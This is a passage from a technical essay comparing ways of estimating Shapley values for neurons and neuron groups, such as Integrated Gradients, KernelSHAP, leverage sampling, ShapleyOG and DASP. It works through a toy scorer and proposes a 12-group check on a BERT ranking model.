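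The largest scores are easier to trust. Removing one expert in an early layer lowered average accuracy by 16%, whereas removing the layer's other seven made little difference. On school mathematics problems, removing the 70 experts with the lowest arithmetic scores hurt performance about as much as removing one high-scoring expert.

In the digit classifiers, the same test can give different results depending on how the network was trained. In networks with 200 hidden neurons, removing the 40 top-scoring neurons reduced accuracy to chance if training had penalised large weights, but only to 50% if it had not. Removing the top-scoring neurons may therefore have little effect even when the scores are accurate, because the network's computation can be spread across many neurons.

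Dixit and colleagues also compute Shapley values for outputs with many components. For the face generator, they use one set of runs to give each filter a separate Shapley value for every pixel. One set of runs could likewise give each group of neurons separate values for a ranker's logit, probability and nDCG@10. Comparing these values would show how much the choice of output changes the scores.

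### Estimators that need fewer runs

Permutation sampling uses each run to update only one or two neurons' scores. Regression methods use every run for all the neurons. They rely on the fact that the Shapley values are the solution to a weighted least-squares problem:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<n}\frac{1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Big[v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big]^2$$

subject to the scores adding up to v(N) − v(∅). In other words, the Shapley values are the best additive approximation to the value function under these weights. KernelSHAP, the estimator behind RankSHAP, solves the problem on a sample of sets. It favours very small and very large ones. With 100 players, it draws sets of size 1 about 25 times as often as sets of size 50.

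Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, choose the sets by leverage, a standard measure of how much each row matters in a regression. They prove that a set's leverage depends only on its size, and that sampling by leverage means choosing each size equally often. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows slightly faster than the number of players n, roughly as n log n. The guarantee is weaker when an additive approximation fits the value function badly, as it does when players interact strongly.

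They tested the method on the input features of tree models for eight datasets, which ranged from four features (Iris flowers) to about 100 (crime statistics). On average, its error was half that of the optimised version of KernelSHAP. With ten runs per feature on the crime data, the mean squared error was 1.4% of the squared length of the vector of true values, compared with 2.3% for KernelSHAP. Ten runs per neuron in BERT-base would take about six minutes for each query and passage, but these tests give little indication of how accurate the estimates would be for 36,864 neurons.

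Much of the accuracy comes from evaluating each set together with its complement, the set of all the other players. Musco and Witter found that this reduced the error by a factor of roughly four or more. The reason is that Shapley values depend only on what Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, call the odd part of the value function:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\tfrac12\big[v(S)-v(N\setminus S)\big]$$

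For the toy scorer, this is −1/2 for h1 alone, −1/2 for h2 alone, 0 for h3 alone and 1 for all three neurons. Each value is 1 less than the sum of the members' Shapley values, so an additive model fits perfectly. The interaction between h1 and h2 has disappeared. Any interaction between two players disappears in the same way, so only interactions among three or more can remain.

ShapleyOG also chooses its sets adaptively. It fits a statistical model that predicts the output for untested sets and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. It then evaluates the pair, a set and its complement, that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. Rundel and colleagues tested it on 15 problems with 13 to 111 players and up to 8,192 evaluations. They also ran it on one problem with 1,024 players, mainly to test the speed of its calculations. The players were parts of a model's input,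 not neurons.

ShapleyOG had the lowest average error across the problems at every budget, and in the best case it needed half as many evaluations as its strongest competitor. But choosing the sets takes up to about 15 minutes for 8,192 evaluations on the larger problems, so for a given total time, ShapleyOG was better only if each evaluation took at least 0.1 seconds.

A single run of a ranker takes much less time than that. But if the value function is nDCG@10 over 50 queries with 100 passages each, one evaluation requires 5,000 runs, which take about five seconds. Adaptive sampling therefore seems best suited to explaining ranking quality, which IG cannot do.

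### How closely IG has matched Shapley values

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) directly compares gradient scores with Shapley values for input features. One network predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, few enough to calculate exact Shapley values with 262,144 evaluations for each of 100 test samples. The other two networks classified DNA sequences of 200 letters and images of 784 pixels. Their reference values came from long runs of permutation sampling, with about 800,000 iterations for each DNA sequence.

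The study measured the average size of the errors and Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the features in the same order. It plots the results for IG as curves without listing the numbers. IG and the other gradient-based methods, which the paper calls fast but coarse approximations, were clearly less accurate than the study's own method, DASP.

DASP accounts for the variation among sets of the same size, which IG leaves out because its path goes only through the mean. For each set size, DASP estimates the mean and spread of the inputs to the first layer's units over random sets of that size. It then passes both through the network, treating the values at each layer as normally distributed.

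The toy scorer shows how much the spread can matter. If each neuron is on with probability 1/2, the ReLU's average output is 0.25, but its output halfway along IG's path is 0. Using a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as h1 + h2 gives an average output of 0.24.

DASP needs a separate rule for passing the mean and spread through each type of layer. The paper describes rules for linear layers, ReLU and max pooling, but a cross-encoder would also need rules for attention and layer normalisation.

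### Coalitions as baselines

*A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tries to bring IG closer to the Shapley value by changing the baseline. Its method, Shapley Integrated Gradients, draws random coalitions and uses each one as a baseline in which the coalition's members are already at their actual values. It then runs IG from each baseline to the full input and averages the scores.

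For the toy scorer, drawing coalitions of zero, one and two neurons equally often gives these averages:

| Method | h1 | h2 | h3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| IG | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Shapley Integrated Gradients | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 1.56 |

The scores of h1 and h2 are closer together than with IG, but h3's score is now too low and the scores no longer add up to the output. A neuron gets no credit when it is already in the baseline coalition, which lowers the total. Liu and colleagues aim only for the right proportions, but these are also wrong, since h3 gets 43% of the total instead of half.

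Using more coalitions would not fix this, because the table already averages over all of them. The Shapley value is computed from the effect of adding one neuron to a coalition, whereas IG from that coalition to the full input divides the effect of adding all the missing neurons among them. Integrating from the coalition to the coalition plus one neuron would give the right quantity, but two forward passes give it without gradients.

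The printed algorithm also chooses a coalition's size using the Shapley weight of a single set, but every size should be equally likely. With 12 players, about 89% of the baselines would contain either no players or all but one. The empty baseline gives ordinary IG, and a baseline with one player missing gives that player's ablation drop.

Liu and colleagues compared the method with exact Shapley values in four small simulated games, two with 12 players and two with 20. In all four, its average rank correlation with the exact values was higher than that of IG with random, zero or mean baselines. On 500 photographs, removing the pixels it scored highest had about the same effect as removing those IG scored highest with a zero or mean baseline.

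None of these studies compares IG with Shapley values for neurons in a ranking model. Ghorbani and Zou score internal units, as do Dixit and colleagues, but neither study measures how closely IG matches Shapley values. The studies that do measure this use input features or players in a game.

### A 12-group check for a ranker

A check with 12 groups would be a practical way to start filling this gap. Each feed-forward layer of BERT-base has 3,072 neurons, which divide evenly into 12 groups of 256. Using a single layer avoids counting the same credit more than once. The check could go as follows:

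1. Choose a layer and an output, such as the logit. Record the layer's activations on the actual query and passage and on a padded text of the same length.
2. Assign the neurons to 12 groups at random. Each neuron belongs to the same group at every token.
3. For each of the 4,096 sets of groups, give the groups in the set their actual activations and the others their padded-text activations. Run the rest of the network and record the output.
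4. Calculate the 12 exact Shapley values from these outputs.
5. Move all the layer's activations together from padded-text to actual values in 100 steps, with one forward and one backward pass per step. Calculate the neurons' IG scores and add them up within each group.
6. Compare the two sets of 12 scores, and repeat for other passages and other random groupings.

If a forward pass takes a millisecond, estimating the Shapley values takes about four seconds per query-passage pair, or a little over an hour for 1,000 pairs. Computing the IG scores takes a fraction of a second per pair.

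The vector that bypasses the layer should keep its actual value in both calculations. Both sets of scores then add up to the change in output when the whole layer goes from its padded-text activations to its actual ones. If the totals differ noticeably, the gradient calculation uses too few steps or the two set-ups don't match. NIG scores come from moving the input, so testing them would mean making the bypass a thirteenth player and using 8,192 runs.

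IG scores and Shapley values can disagree because they use different baselines, even when the gradients are not at fault. For the toy scorer, IG with a baseline of zero gives 2/3, 1/3 and 1. Shapley values with the mean activations of 1, 1 and 0 as the baseline are 1, 0 and 1. The differences of 1/3 for h1 and h2 come entirely from the baselines, since IG with the mean baseline also gives exactly 1, 0 and 1. Comparing IG scores for the logit with Shapley values for the probability would cause a similar mismatch.

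Rank correlation measures how well IG orders the groups, which matters most when choosing groups to ablate. With only 12 groups, the correlation from one input is weak evidence, because the correlation between two random orders has a standard deviation of 0.30. Random groups of 256 neurons may also have such similar scores that small errors reorder them. Sorting the neurons into groups by IG score would spread the scores out, but it could make the correlation higher than it would be for groups chosen in other ways.

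Subtracting a group's Shapley value from its IG sum gives the error in its credit. In the toy scorer with each neuron as its own group, the errors are 1/6, −1/6 and 0. The rank correlation is 0.87, even though h1's score is a third too high and h2's is a third too low. It helps to average both the errors and their absolute values over many passages, because a group that gets too much credit on some passages and too little on others can have an average error near zero.

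The same 4,096 outputs also give every group's ablation drop and the interaction between any two groups. Running all the sets for each of a query's 100 candidate passages would take about seven minutes and give exact Shapley values for nDCG@10. Comparing these with the IG scores would show whether the groups that raise the logit also improve the ranking.

IG's scores for the neurons within a group can be wrong even when its group scores match the Shapley values. If h1 and h2 form a group in the toy scorer, both methods assign a score of 1 to the group and 1 to h3, so the check detects no error. But IG's scores for h1 and h2 each differ from their Shapley values by 1/6.

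The gradient scores and the direct estimates can also disagree about a group when every neuron's score is correct. For h1·h2·h3, IG gives each neuron its exact Shapley value of 1/3, so the scores for h1 and h2 sum to 2/3. If h1 and h2 are treated as one player, that player's Shapley value is 1/2. The difference of 1/6 comes from treating the group as one player, not from the gradients.

Permutation sampling on single neurons can separate these causes for a few inputs. One order of the layer's 3,072 neurons takes about three seconds, so 100 orders take about five minutes. Adding up the neurons' contributions within each group estimates the quantity that summed IG scores are supposed to approximate. If a group's sum has a standard deviation of 0.5 across orders, the standard error of its mean over 100 orders is 0.05. The same orders provide estimates for any other grouping of the layer, though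 for much smaller groups the sampling error may be large compared with the scores.

Between these extremes, one could divide the layer into 96 groups of 32 neurons. That is too many groups to compute exact Shapley values, but it is within the range of players on which Rundel and colleagues tested ShapleyOG. If the errors grow as the groups shrink from 256 neurons to 32, good agreement at 256 does not justify trusting the scores of single neurons.
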